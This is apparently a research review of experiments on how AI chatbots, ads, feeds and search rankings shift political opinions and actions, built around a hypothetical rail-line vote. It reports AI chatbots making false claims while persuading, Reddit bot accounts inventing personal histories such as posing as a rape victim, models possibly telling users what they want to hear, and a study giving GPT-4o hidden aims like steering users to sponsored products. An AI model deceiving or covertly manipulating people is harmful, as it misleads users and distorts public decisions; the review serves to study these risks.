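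After conversations averaging ten minutes, about 44% of the people who had discussed policy said their views had changed. On a scale from 0 to 10, individual answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on the political questions and 1.30 on the questions about chatbots. These averages count movement in either direction, so they do not measure a push towards one side. More importantly, proposals that gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain it after the chatbot conversations. If there were no real association, chance would produce one this strong about 2% of the time for the political questions and 1% for those about chatbots. The researchers found no such pattern among people who talked about travel.

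The chatbot conversations did not fully reproduce the effects of deliberation. The polls had narrowed the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points, but the conversations left it almost unchanged. Hewitt and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the models told people what they wanted to hear, which fellow citizens of another party are less inclined to do. They also found that the six models changed people's views in almost the same way, so someone who consults a second chatbot may get a less independent opinion than she expects.

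### Who decides what the chatbot argues for

In both experiments, researchers gave the chatbot a benign task, but the same skill can be used for other aims. In their second experiment, Chen and colleagues had one model argue for immigrants' access to lower tuition fees and against a higher federal minimum wage. Its effects were similar to those of the campaign advertisements on both issues.

The factual claims a chatbot uses to persuade people may be false. The UK's AI Security Institute found that training and prompting techniques that make models more persuasive also make them less accurate. Simon notes that some of the most persuasive models in the institute's experiments were among the least accurate, though he does not think this puts elections at much risk. The Reddit accounts made up personal histories, posing in different discussions as a rape victim and a counsellor for abuse survivors.

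Simon and Altay also accept that language models can cherry-pick facts to support dubious positions. A resident who had read mostly about the rail line's shorter journeys would score higher than before on a quiz about the line, so a study that tested only her knowledge would count her as better informed, even if she was now wrong about whether the line is worth the money.

The reassuring results also come from models released for general use. GPT-4 failed to talk people out of believing in a true conspiracy, but that is little evidence of what a model could do if its provider had trained it to deceive. And a provider that slanted answers on a single subject would barely change a correlation across 65 proposals. Hewitt and colleagues recommend investigating large departures from the deliberative polls one at a time, and would worry most about any that benefited the company behind the model.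 This requires a poll to compare against, and for a local question such as the rail line, someone would first have to hold one.

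## What targeted advertising and feeds have been shown to do

Researchers have tested political advertising on tens of thousands and sometimes millions of people. They usually find that ads shown near a national election change very few votes, or none that they can detect. Experiments on feeds have given less consistent results, and some recent ones found shifts in political opinion.

### Campaign contact and advertisements

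Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, reviewed 40 earlier studies from the United States. In a typical study, a campaign contacts a random part of its voter list by leaflet, phone or canvasser, and researchers later compare these voters with the rest. The table gives the average change in support and the range of values that fit the data.

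| Type of vote and timing | Average effect, percentage points | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.1 | −0.3 to 0.6 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.1 | −0.2 to 4.5 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.6 | −2.5 to 1.4 |
| Primary election | 4.5 | −1.4 to 10.4 |
| Ballot measure | 3.2 | 1.4 to 5.0 |

In the last two months of a general election, campaign contact wins over about one voter in 800, which Kalla and Broockman regard as practically zero. They argue that by then voters know each candidate's party and have heard most of the arguments they care to remember. A ballot measure has no party label, so a leaflet may contain the first argument a voter has read about it. The vote on the rail line is a ballot measure, so if the parties stay out of it, both leaflets and chatbots should have more influence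 there than in a presidential race.

Face-to-face conversation did no better in general elections. Kalla and Broockman added nine studies of their own with Working America, an organisation that sends canvassers door to door. The canvassers asked each voter which issue mattered most, then discussed the candidates' records on it. The average effect was again zero, so a conversation that responds to the individual isn't enough by itself to persuade voters.

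One exception was Working America, which ran early experiments to find which kinds of voters its canvassers could persuade, and then concentrated on them. According to the Scholars Strategy Network (2017), this won 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in one state than choosing voters by polling and intuition.

*The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) provides the broadest evidence on video advertisements. In each of 29 weeks during the 2016 presidential race, the researchers randomly assigned a sample of Americans to watch either current campaign advertisements or one for car insurance. They ran 59 experiments with 49 campaign advertisements and 34,000 people. On average, an advertisement moved people's rating of a candidate by 0.049 points on a five-point scale, or about 1.2 points on a 0–100 scale. It moved voting intentions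 by 0.7 percentage points, which the researchers could not distinguish from chance. Attacks worked about as well as positive messages, and independents were no easier to persuade than party supporters.

These experiments measured the effect of one more advertisement on people who had probably seen many already. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) tested a whole campaign. Acronym, a left-leaning organisation, spent $8.9 million over eight months on social media advertisements against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden. It targeted 2 million persuadable voters in five closely contested states and kept a random group out of the campaign for comparison. People in the advertising group saw an average of 754 advertisements each.

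Overall turnout didn't change, but it rose by 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned towards Biden and fell by 0.3 among those who leaned towards Trump. The difference between the two groups was only narrowly statistically significant. Geissler, Maarouf and colleagues (2025), in *A Comment on 'A 2 Million-Person, Campaign-Wide Field Experiment'*, reproduced these estimates but found larger effects with a different statistical method. They attribute the larger effects to the method and do not question the original findings. Neither analysis covers how people voted, so the campaign may have changed some votes undetected.

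In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) worked with Meta to recruit 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users, and removed all political advertisements from the feeds of randomly chosen groups of them for the six weeks before the 2020 election. The average Facebook user in the control group saw 23 political advertisements a week. They found that removing the advertisements had no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarisation, turnout, donations or opinions of the candidates. The study was precise enough to rule out effects on opinions of Trump above 0.024 standard deviations (SD), which is 0.6 points on a 0–100 scale with an SD of 25.

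The way campaigns used Facebook explains part of this. Most presidential advertisements went to people who already supported the party. Of these advertisements, 46% asked for donations and only 26% tried to persuade. Undecided voters also saw fewer political advertisements than others. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how well a company could persuade undecided people if it set out to do so.

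The experiment was too small to show whether the advertisements were a waste of money. The researchers' best estimate is that showing them to 100 people gained a party 2 net votes, counting a switch from one candidate to the other as two. The plausible range runs from a loss of 0.2 votes to a gain of 4.2. Each person in the control group saw $1.39 more of presidential advertising from their own party than from the other, so the best estimate implies about $70 per net vote. Allcott and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of $170 per vote for television. The true effect might be zero, or it might be large enough to make Facebook cheaper than television.

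### What microtargeting adds

Cambridge Analytica, which worked on Trump's 2016 campaign, made microtargeting famous. It said it could use psychological profiles to influence voters, and its parent company claimed in its marketing to have over 5,000 pieces of data on each of 230 million American adults. Some of the data used for the profiles came from millions of Facebook users, most of whom had never agreed to share it.

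In 2020, Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), reported to Parliament on an investigation it had launched in 2017. It concluded that Cambridge Analytica's models were exaggerated and probably inaccurate, according to ITPro's *Cambridge Analytica models were exaggerated and ineffective, ICO claims*. The Information Commissioner described the company's methods as mainly "well recognised processes using commonly available technology", as quoted in the International Institute of Communications' *No evidence that Cambridge Analytica misused data* (2020). She also found no significant involvement by the company in the Brexit vote, according to Research Live's *Cambridge Analytica ‘not involved’ in EU referendum, finds ICO*.

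In Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2020), a former member of the parliamentary committee that had requested the findings objected that the regulator had sent a narrow letter instead of the full report it had promised. Either way, personal data had been misused, and the investigation led to a fine for Facebook. But the regulator examined the company's records and models, which can't show how many votes its advertisements changed.

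*Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion*, by Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017), was the academic study that seemed to support the company's claims. They ran Facebook advertisements that reached more than 3.5 million people, and used "likes" to infer how extraverted or open to new experience the audience was. Advertisements that suited the audience's personality drew up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than those that did not. These are relative increases in very low rates. In the experiment that sold beauty products, 390 of the about 3.1 million people who saw the advertisements bought something.

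The design also had a flaw, which Eckles, Gordon and Johnson explained in a 2018 reply, *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity*. Facebook's delivery software may have shown the matching advertisements to people who were more likely to buy for reasons unrelated to personality. The same software skewed the audiences in the experiment by Ali and colleagues.

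In *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) tested policy advertisements in survey experiments where they controlled who saw which message. They used the results to predict which advertisement would work best on each person, and compared this targeting with simpler strategies, such as showing everyone the advertisement that had tested best overall. When all the advertisements concerned the same policy, targeting was on average at least 70% more persuasive than the simpler strategies. At that rate, if an untargeted advertisement moved opinion by 2 points, a targeted one would move it by at least 3.4.

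But the advantage appeared mainly for one of the two policies, and it was smaller when the researchers used targeting to choose which policy to talk about. MIT News reports that targeting by one personal attribute worked as well as targeting by several. This weakens the idea that the company with the most personal data has the most power to persuade.

Language models make it cheap to write a separate advertisement for each type of person. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, which reports four studies of political advertisements matched to personality, estimates that matching would persuade an extra 2,490 people out of every 100,000. People counted as persuaded if they rated the advertisement above the middle of a persuasiveness scale, so the estimate measures how convincing they found it and could overstate any change in their opinions. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025)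 found that warning people about the targeting didn't remove its advantage (*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*).

In another experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4 used readers' political and demographic attributes to tailor messages to them. According to *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, these messages were no more persuasive than the best general one. All these experiments used finished messages, so they don't show how much knowing about a person might add to persuasion in a conversation.

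### What happens when the feed changes

A feed is closer to a chatbot in one respect, because the company that runs it decides what all its users see. A drastic way to study its influence is to remove it. *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* (Allcott and Gentzkow, 2024) describes an experiment in which people gave up one of the two platforms before the vote. They participated less in politics, mainly because they participated less online. Those who gave up Facebook also knew less about general news, although they may have believed less online misinformation.

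Other researchers in the same collaboration with Meta kept people on the platform but changed their feeds. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) covers 23,391 Facebook users and 21,373 Instagram users, some of whom saw posts in chronological order for three months instead of in Meta's usual ranking. Those users spent less time on the platforms and saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but their knowledge and political attitudes did not detectably change. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 23,377 users. Cutting posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third had no measurable effect on any of eight sets of attitudes.

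Meta temporarily changed its ordinary ranking around the 2020 election to limit misinformation, as Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* The control group in the ranking experiment therefore used an unusually cautious feed for part of the study, so the comparison may understate the effects of Meta's normal ranking.

Experiments on X have found larger effects. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned nearly 5,000 active American users to the ranked or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one became more conservative on several questions. For example, they were about 5 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans stress. Their party loyalty and feelings about the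 other party did not change significantly.

People who moved the other way, from the ranked feed to the chronological one, showed no comparable change. The researchers found a likely reason. The ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, and they still saw those activists' posts after switching to the chronological feed. The ranked feed also showed more conservative posts and fewer from traditional news organisations. The experiment does not show that anyone at X intended to favour conservatives, since a ranking that promotes posts that get replies and reposts can favour one side by accident.

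Researchers can also change X's feed without the company's help. For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues gave 1,256 volunteers a browser extension that reordered their feeds during the 2024 presidential campaign. The extension used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules, then moved them up or down. Over ten days, seeing fewer of these posts made people about 2 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them about 2 points colder. The shift was small, but few users would notice the reordering that caused it.

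### Search rankings and undecided people

A search engine resembles a chatbot even more closely, because people come to it with a question. In *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact on the outcomes of elections* (2015), Epstein and Robertson ran five experiments with 4,556 undecided people in the United States and India to test whether the order of search results could change votes. Participants researched an election on a mock search engine after being randomly assigned to see top results that favoured one candidate, the other or neither.

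Biased rankings shifted the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more. The percentage describes growth in a candidate's support:

shift = (supporters after − supporters before) ÷ supporters before

If 50 out of 100 people favour a candidate before searching and 60 do afterwards, the shift is 20% of the original supporters, or 10 percentage points. In some versions, the researchers placed one result favouring the other candidate near the top, and few or no participants then noticed the bias.

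These effects are far larger than those of advertising, partly because of the setting. Most of the American participants were choosing between candidates in an Australian election, about whom they knew almost nothing, and the mock search engine was their only source. The effect was smaller in India, where the participants were voters during a real campaign. The American experiments are therefore a poor match for a presidential election and a better one for a resident who knows nothing about the rail line and spends fifteen minutes looking it up, especially if she uses only one source.

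### Small effects under one company's control

Suppose 200,000 people vote on the rail line, with 99,000 in favour and 101,000 against. If 1,001 opponents change sides, the line wins. That is about 0.5% of the voters, a smaller change than most experiments could detect. A company that reached 60% of the voters and won over one in every hundred of them would change 1,200 votes, enough to reverse the result.

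Unlike a campaign, the owner of a feed or chatbot can deny opponents the same chance to reach voters, and it doesn't have to pay for each voter it reaches. Acronym paid about $4.50 per voter.

However, controlling the channel would not help if messages had no effect on each person. Kalla and Broockman found that campaign contact made no difference, and rival messages cannot easily explain this. The experiments compared voters randomly assigned to be contacted or not, and an opposing campaign had no way of knowing which voters to answer. Both groups heard the opposition's usual messages. A company that could silence those messages might do better, but party loyalty would remain. Central control is more dangerous where people start with less information, as in ballot measures and elections for obscure offices.

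*How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) examined 146 experiments in which American campaigns tested 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 people. Some advertisements worked better than others, but common theories of persuasion were poor at predicting which. Campaigns can therefore gain an edge by testing their advertisements, and those with the money to show the best ones widely gain the most. A chatbot provider with a large audience would be able to test messages and show the most effective ones widely, which could add to its advantage.

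### Weeks and years

Almost all these experiments lasted between a few minutes and a few months, while people use the same platform for years. Whether small effects add up depends on how quickly they fade. If a feed pushes opinion by the same amount each month, and people keep the same share of the accumulated effect from one month to the next, the total approaches:

long-run effect = monthly effect ÷ (1 − share kept each month)

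If a push adds 0.2 points a month on a 0–100 scale and people keep 90% of the accumulated effect each month, the total is 0.38 points after two months and eventually approaches 2 points. If they keep only half, the total is 0.30 points after two months and never exceeds 0.4. Even the Facebook advertising experiment was not precise enough to distinguish 0.38 from 0.30, or either from zero. A study of that length could miss the effect whether or not it would grow large enough to matter after several years.

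Evidence that persuasive effects fade gives some reason to doubt that repeated exposure would build up a large effect. Kalla and Broockman found that the effects of early campaign contact had disappeared by election day. In the tuition experiment by Chen and colleagues, the chatbot's effect fell from 13 points to about 5 after five weeks. If the effect kept fading at that rate, repeating the conversation every five weeks would never produce more than about 1.6 times the effect of the first one. But the remaining effect may fade more slowly after the first few weeks, which would make this figure too low.

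The X experiment suggests how influence can last even if each post is soon forgotten. The ranked feed changed whom people followed, and the accounts they had added kept supplying new posts after the ranking was gone. Lasting influence of this kind also makes it harder to interpret experiments that remove advertisements or ranking. After ten years on a platform, a person's friends, habits and opinions may all reflect it, and six weeks without its advertisements or three months without its ranking would not undo that. A null result could mean either that the platform never influenced her or that its influence lasts longer than the study.

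## How far an openly persuasive conversation moves people

When researchers instruct a chatbot to argue for a policy and pay people to talk to it, average opinion often moves by about ten points on a 0–100 scale within minutes. Experiments on advertisements and feeds rarely find shifts this large. But most of the shift fades within months, and in at least one trial a good written text persuaded people as well as the conversation did.

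### One experiment, step by step

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three linked experiments run in Britain between December 2024 and May 2025, with 76,977 participants, 19 language models and 707 political issues.

The researchers recruited all participants through the survey site Prolific. Participants first rated their agreement with several statements about an issue, from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigned them either to a control group, which had no persuasive conversation, or to a conversation with a model instructed to persuade them of a position chosen in advance. The software also randomly chose the model's strategy, such as telling stories or presenting evidence. Participants earned their fee after two turns of conversation and could continue for up to ten. The average conversation lasted seven turns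 and nine minutes. Afterwards, participants rated the statements again.

In the average condition, the conversation raised agreement by 9.4 points compared with the control group, and by 15.2 points among people who had disagreed with the position beforehand. A resident who started at 20 on the rail line would end at about 35, still opposed. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a chatbot combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training would move the average participant by 15.9 points and initial opponents by 26.5.

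Larger models were more persuasive, but post-training mattered more than size. Models trained with ten times as much computing power were about 1.6 points more persuasive. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, differed by 3.5 points, although they were about the same size. The researchers attribute this gap to OpenAI's post-training, whose details they could not see.

The researchers also trained models specifically to persuade. Using 56,283 conversations, they trained a second model to predict how much each possible reply would change a person's mind. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of two freely available Llama models by an average of 2.3 points. The smaller model's effect rose from about 6 points to 9, level with that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial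 models gained only about 0.6 points.

A campaign could train a small free model to persuade about as well as a commercial one, so one company would find it hard to keep this skill to itself.

### Conversation or text

Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message written by the same model instead of talking to it. Conversation was more effective than the message by 2.9 points (41%) for GPT-4o and by 3.6 points (52%) for the larger GPT-4.5. By these figures, the message alone moved people by about 7 points and conversation by a little over 10, so the message produced roughly two thirds of the conversation's effect.

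The remaining third need not come from the back-and-forth itself, since a nine-minute conversation has room for many more arguments than a 200-word message. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that messages designed to make people think through an issue by interacting were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that earlier studies with such results were smaller than theirs.

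Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) used a more demanding comparison in a vaccine trial, *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*. They recruited 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain. The children were old enough for the vaccine against human papillomavirus, which can cause cancer, but had not had it as far as their parents knew. On average, parents rated their likelihood of getting the child vaccinated within a year at 27 out of 100.

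One group of parents read their government's standard information about the vaccine. Two others talked for at least three minutes to GPT-4o, which had been told to encourage vaccination and given each parent's main reason for hesitating. A control group received nothing. In Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health’s Existing Tools*, Sehgal says "it would have been easy" to get a positive result by comparing the chatbot only with no information or very weak information.

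| What the parents received | Average length | Immediate effect on intention, SD |
|---|---|---|
| Government material | 589–680 words, depending on the country | 0.53 |
| Chatbot in its usual style | 821 words | 0.48 |
| Chatbot limited to three sentences per message | 373 words | 0.33 |

The difference between the government material and the usual chatbot is well within the margin of error. None of the three raised the number of parents who later said their child had been vaccinated.

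The results of the British experiments and the vaccine trial are compatible if the amount and quality of the information matter more than the back-and-forth of conversation. The British researchers compared a conversation with a short message, while Sehgal and colleagues compared one with an official text of several hundred words, and the chatbot that wrote least had the smallest effect. However, different things may influence opinions on national policy and parents' plans for their own children.

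Parents also had to keep the official text on their screens for at least three minutes, and 98% of those who answered said they had read it carefully. Few residents would give a leaflet about the rail line that much attention. If text and conversation persuade equally well once people pay attention, a popular chatbot's advantage would come mainly from its audience.

### Elections and advertisements

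Views of presidential candidates shift much less than views of policies. During the 2024 race, Lin and colleagues had an AI argue for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump to more than 2,000 Americans. Preferences moved by 2 to 3 points on a 0–100 scale, according to referees' reports on an early draft in Nature's *Peer Review File*. The AI also persuaded people in a smaller experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics. One referee asked how many participants had switched sides, since someone who moves from 100 to 98 has conceded very little.

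The published article adds experiments on elections in Canada and Poland. The Berkman Klein Center's *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025) quotes the article's conclusion that these dialogues "can meaningfully change voter attitudes and voting intentions" in all three countries. According to Nature Asia, facts and evidence about policy worked better than arguments about a candidate's character.

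The American shift is about twice the 1.2 points that Coppock and colleagues measured for a single advertisement in the 2016 presidential race. But Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, warn that such comparisons are unreliable because the studies had different participants and settings. They ran two experiments with 19,145 people and seven models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and measured the share of people who supported a policy.

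In August 2025 the researchers compared chatbots directly with a campaign advertisement for giving undocumented immigrants lower college fees. The chatbots raised support by 20.3 percentage points and the advertisement by 13.5. On the minimum wage, chatbots arguing against an increase raised opposition by 13.6 points. The advertisement on that issue failed to load, so the researchers used the result of an earlier experiment, which was 5.9 points after adjusting for differences between the participants. Only the college fees comparison was therefore randomised.

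The newer models seem to be more persuasive than campaign advertisements, whereas an older chatbot only matched them in the 2025 experiments by Chen, Kalla and colleagues. But the advertisement in the newer experiments lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while the typical conversation had seven turns and more than 600 words from the chatbot. The newer experiments didn't test a longer video, like the three-minute one that had done as well as the older chatbot.

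The second experiment, in November 2025, showed large differences between providers. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the answers of about 19 in every 100 people, OpenAI's GPT-5 about 16, Google's Gemini 3 about 15 and xAI's Grok 4 about 12. The chatbots argued against each participant's existing view, and were better at moving people towards the liberal position than the conservative one. That could be because the models argue better for liberal policies, or because the participants who opposed those policies were easier to persuade.

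### Against expert humans

A ten-point effect would be less remarkable if any well-informed person could produce it. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues compared chatbots with human persuaders in a series of experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Most of the experiments concerned ten British policies. Participants exchanged text messages with a partner without being told whether it was a person, and a control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic.

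| Human persuaders | Effect on agreement, points | AI's lead, points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies they thought they could argue best, spent an average of eight paid hours preparing, and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. AI still beat them by 4.6 points. None of the 275 human persuaders had an estimated effect as large as the AI average.

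For the next experiment, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could practise against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's opinion, and read what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts, but their effect rose by only about a point, which could be chance.

The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the coached debaters had averaged 54 words in 95 seconds. When the researchers then limited the AI to about the debaters' length and speed, its lead over them disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a plausible range of about 1.7 points either way. People continued talking to the slower AI for just as many turns, so shorter conversations do not explain why the lead disappeared.

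These results apply to typed conversations between strangers. A voter's brother may have more influence on her vote than a world-champion debater. The researchers also prevented people from pasting text, so a campaigner with prepared answers could do better than the human persuaders did.

### How much depends on facts

In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tested eight instructions for how a model should persuade. The most effective was to provide as much relevant evidence as it could, which had an average effect of 10.6 points, against 8.3 for a simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Two methods from campaigning did worse than the simple instruction: moral reframing, which presents an issue in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which draws out personal experiences without judging them.

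The researchers measured each conversation's information density, meaning the number of checkable claims it contained. Across the eight instructions, each extra claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. Differences in information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all the conditions they tested. Giving the model information about the person added less than half a point.

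The slowed-down AI provides a better test, because the researchers deliberately changed how much it could write. It made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, and its effect fell by 4.2 points. Participants' ratings of the strength of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points on a 0–100 scale. Their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by about half as much. The human persuaders who made more claims were also more effective, so information density may explain persuasion by people too.

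Chen, Kalla and Le gave newer models the same instruction to provide evidence and found no overall gain. In the November experiment, the instruction appeared to help Claude and Grok but reduced GPT-5's effect from 20.4 to 11.0 percentage points. Conversations that relied heavily on named sources and figures were no more persuasive than others. In the most persuasive conversations, the model urged people to do something, such as contact their state representative.

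The two teams measured information differently. Hackenburg and colleagues counted every checkable claim, while Chen, Kalla and Le had a language model rate the prominence of sources and numbers on a five-point scale. An answer can make many factual claims without citing anything. Even so, the results for GPT-5 show that an instruction that makes one model more persuasive may make another less so, and a provider would have to test the effect on its own model.

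### The cost in accuracy

The extra claims were often false. In the 2025 experiments, reviewers rated 81% of all claims as accurate, using a language model whose judgments mostly agreed with professional fact-checkers'. But instructing the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to provide evidence cut its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. This version was also far less accurate than the less persuasive August 2024 version. The researchers estimated that nearly 30% of the claims made by the most persuasive possible chatbot would be inaccurate.

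False claims don't seem to make a chatbot more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model that fills an answer with facts may run out of reliable ones and continue with unreliable ones. In the contest with human experts, however, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, so false claims evidently didn't make the chatbots much less persuasive.

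A provider that wanted to win people over to the rail line could therefore reward its chatbot for changing people's minds, without needing to train it to lie. Errors about costs or passenger numbers might increase as a side effect. The provider could also try to keep the chatbot persuasive while checking its facts. When the researchers trained Llama models to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations, the models became about 5 percentage points more accurate, but no more persuasive.

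Errors can also favour one side without anybody intending it. Lin and colleagues told their models to be truthful, but the models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai suggest that persuasion by AI can exploit imbalances in what the models "know".

### From opinions to actions

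*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots could persuade people to sign real petitions, which takes more effort than changing an answer on a rating scale. The petitions covered subjects such as nuclear disarmament and democratic reform. To count as having signed, people had to go to another website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive messages from the organisation behind the petition. The two experiments collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 British adults.

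In the first experiment, people who talked to the chatbot about the petition were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign it than people who chatted about something neutral. In the second, the difference was 19.7 points. The conversations averaged seven minutes. Donations also rose, by 8 pence per person in the first experiment.

The researchers then checked whether the versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most also produced the most signatures. They measured this with a correlation, which is 1 if two things rise and fall exactly together and 0 if there is no linear relation. It was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second, and neither result differed reliably from zero. With so few versions to compare, the experiments could have missed a moderate relation.

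The second experiment also suggests that opinions and actions respond to different things. Instructing the chatbot to provide facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of eight for getting signatures, with an effect of 16.2 points. A version that could combine all the strategies, including helping people plan when they would act, had an effect of 23.7 points on signatures.

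The conversations mainly changed the opinions of people who had not supported the cause, but the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it. In a close vote on the rail line, a chatbot might therefore help more by getting supporters to the polls than by converting opponents. The experiments don't show whether a chatbot could raise turnout, because voting takes more effort than signing an online petition during a paid survey.

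AI also did better than people at raising money. In the last part of the contest with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and let them donate any of it to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, participants who talked to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21 pence more on average, and those who talked to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years gave about 7 pence more. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and could no longer detect either effect.

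### How quickly the effect fades

In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained one month after the conversation. Lin and colleagues' early draft reported that around a third of the effect on candidate preferences remained after more than a month. In the vaccine trial, neither chatbot had a detectable effect after 45 days, while the government material still had a modest one.

Hackenburg and colleagues have the longest follow-up. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, they asked participants in the contest for their opinions again, and 2,782 replied. AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

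That is a large loss, but less than the first month would have suggested. If people kept 40% of the effect each month, 12.9 points would shrink within five months to

12.9 × 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.13 points

The remaining effect was 1.9 points (plausible range 0.4 to 3.3), which suggests that fading slows after the first weeks. The comparison with the one-month figure is rough because that figure comes from different models and issues.

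To influence a single vote, a provider could have its chatbot argue for the rail line in the last week beforehand, so that most of the effect would remain when people voted. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would add to the remaining effect or only restore what had faded.

The persistence also makes it less likely that participants were just guessing what the researchers hoped to find and answering accordingly, since they would have little reason to keep doing so months later.

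### Paid people and persuasive instructions

In all these experiments, researchers paid the participants and chose the conversation topics. Even so, parents in the vaccine trial dropped out more often when assigned to a chatbot. Of those 648 parents, 72 started that part of the survey but did not finish the conversation and answer the main question. Among the 649 others, 20 dropped out at the same stage. People who ask a chatbot about politics at home have chosen to do so, so they might be more attentive than paid participants, or they might have already made up their minds.

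The persuasion was also unusually open. According to Nature Asia, Lin and colleagues' participants knew that the AI would try to change their minds, so they could be on their guard. Participants in the contest with human experts got no such warning, but they could see that their partner was arguing for one side.

In each case, the chatbots argued for a position because the researchers told them to, and they almost never refused. In Chen, Kalla and Le's August experiment, the models followed the instruction in every conversation. In November, the researchers found one exception, in which Claude discussed both sides instead.

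## Whether knowing the person makes a chatbot more persuasive

One would expect a chatbot that knows a person's age, politics and worries to persuade her better than one that knows nothing about her. In most experiments with real people, the difference has been small or undetectable. But personalisation can mean at least four things, and researchers have tested some of them far more than others. A chatbot arguing for the rail line could:

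1. fit its case to a profile it had before the conversation began, such as the resident's age, party and personality;
2. answer what she has just said, for example that passenger forecasts are always too rosy;
3. use its memory of earlier conversations, such as her complaint about her commute;
4. keep a record, over months, of which arguments have changed her mind, and use that kind again.

Some uses of personal information are ordinary good reasoning. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) gives the example of recommending a break from work to someone with a history of burnout, where that history is a good reason for the advice. The same paper lists more worrying uses, such as exploiting a trait like neuroticism, or learning that a user doubts human-caused climate change and then leaving out information that contradicts that view.

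### Giving the chatbot a profile

In their 2025 experiments in Britain, Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of personalising a chatbot's replies. The simplest was to add each participant's starting score on the issue, and their written reasons for it, to the model's instructions. The researchers also trained models on conversations labelled with those answers and nine further facts, such as age, gender and party. Finally, they gave all this information to a second model, which chose the most persuasive of the chatbot's draft replies. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to the effect of a conversation (plausible range 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point. The average conversation moved people by 9.4 points, so personalisation made it roughly 5% more effective.

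Giving the chatbot a profile of the user made no clear difference to hidden persuasion either. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 British and American adults asked GPT-4o for practical advice on subjects such as money, health and relationships. They first answered questions about their background, values and personality, and the chatbot received their answers in three of the six conditions. In some conditions the researchers had secretly given it a harmful aim, such as steering people towards sponsored products. In others it had a benign aim, such as pointing out cheaper alternatives, or no aim.

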